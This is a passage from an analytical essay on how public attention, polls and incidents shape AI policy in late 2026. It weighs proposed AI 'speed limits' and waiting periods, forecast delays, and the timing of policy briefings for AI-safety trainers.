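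Opinion polls measure attention imperfectly because they ask people about subjects they might never have raised themselves. About eight in ten respondents in the AP-NORC survey thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, but most said the same of growing the economy and limiting environmental harm, so the answers don't show what people would give up for human control. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself, so legislators who follow the polls might concentrate on misuse.

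### November 2026

The METR report is close to the opposite of ChatGPT, because it provided a lot of evidence without a dramatic event. The same day, Scripps News ran the Associated Press story under the title *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But the quickest responses came from specialists. Forecasters moved their dates within a week, and Jurkovic told nontechnical people in AI safety to drop slow work. California's officials made their recommendations eleven days after the report, but they were carrying out an order that Governor Newsom had signed in September.

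On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he asked for more than he had in the first. He wanted legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days initially, before a company could use a much more capable model to develop its successors. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. In the just over eleven weeks between the essays, he had seen both a surge of public concern and METR's findings. His wish for a speed limit follows most directly from the evidence that AI was accelerating its own development.

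So specialists mostly responded to evidence, and the official steps followed attention. Two months of closely spaced events can't establish much more than that.

### Attention as a trigger

Public attention is useful as a signpost because anyone can track news stories, poll results or calls from legislators' offices without access to an AI company's private data. It also indicates whether people will read a briefing, which a time horizon doesn't.

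Attention fades, though, and this hurts slow groups most. Suppose an incident doubles the value of briefings, and the extra value halves every two months. For trainers whose briefings are ready on the day, briefings would be worth an average of 24% more than usual over the following year, which lowers their switching point from 0.636 to 0.53. If they start preparing only then and publish four months later, they lose most of this benefit, because the average gain over their first year of briefings is only 6% and the switching point is 0.61.

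Attention also follows vivid events more than important ones. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found that a mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in the state over the next year, and that each death in a mass shooting prompted dozens of times as many bills as an ordinary gun killing. An AI system that does most of a company's research might matter far more than a chatbot that insults a senator, yet get much less coverage. A campaign group that uses public attention as a trigger can also set it off itself, since its job is to attract attention.

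Grace describes colleagues who fear public attention and treat the public as a wild god that nobody should wake, but she thinks the danger is small. The administration's attacks on effective altruism suggest a narrower risk, that attention will make particular messengers unwelcome. Some legislators could become more interested in talking about AI but less willing to hear about it from the trainers.

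### Proposals written before the incident

Kingdon's and Birkland's findings both favour having a proposal ready, and Jurkovic's plan to lobby after a major incident depends on having one. Events in the autumn give this approach some support. METR had already worked with AI companies on assessing risk, so it was plausible to ask for embedded evaluators in September, and Amodei says the White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry.

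Preparation also lets a group judge an offer while people are still discussing it. The AI Futures Project had spent months modelling ways to slow AI, and it replied to Amodei's second essay the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated what each measure would do if it were in force from January 2027.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
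|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, proposed as law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | |

These are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the last figure. The waiting periods would also have to apply throughout the period of rapid progress. Even so, the six-week delay sounds three times as long as the 14-day wait but achieves far less. A legislator with a week to respond to an incident could easily choose the less effective one.

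Lifland and his colleagues think all three fall well short. In their view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

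Incidents may not lead to good policy even when somebody has prepared for them. Luca and his colleagues found that after a mass shooting, Republican-controlled legislatures passed 75% more laws that loosened gun rules, while Democratic-controlled ones showed no significant change. An incident gives every side a chance to pass what it already wanted. After an AI disaster, officials who see the main danger in China could use the moment to fund faster development. A weak response can also close the policy window, as Kingdon warned. Once six companies had signed an accord, officials who wanted to move on could say they had acted.

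Good policy does not always need a disaster either. An EconoTimes article describes the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms before it had caused any known harm. But those scientists were not competing for a market, and the article contrasts them with Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

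For the trainers, public attention is a better guide to when to publish than to how many of them should move. They could add a small trigger. If three legislators' offices asked for help within a month, the director would send out the prepared briefings within a week and release one person to answer questions. Newsom's order left just over eight weeks before California's recommendations were due, and trainers with finished drafts could have used almost all of that time.
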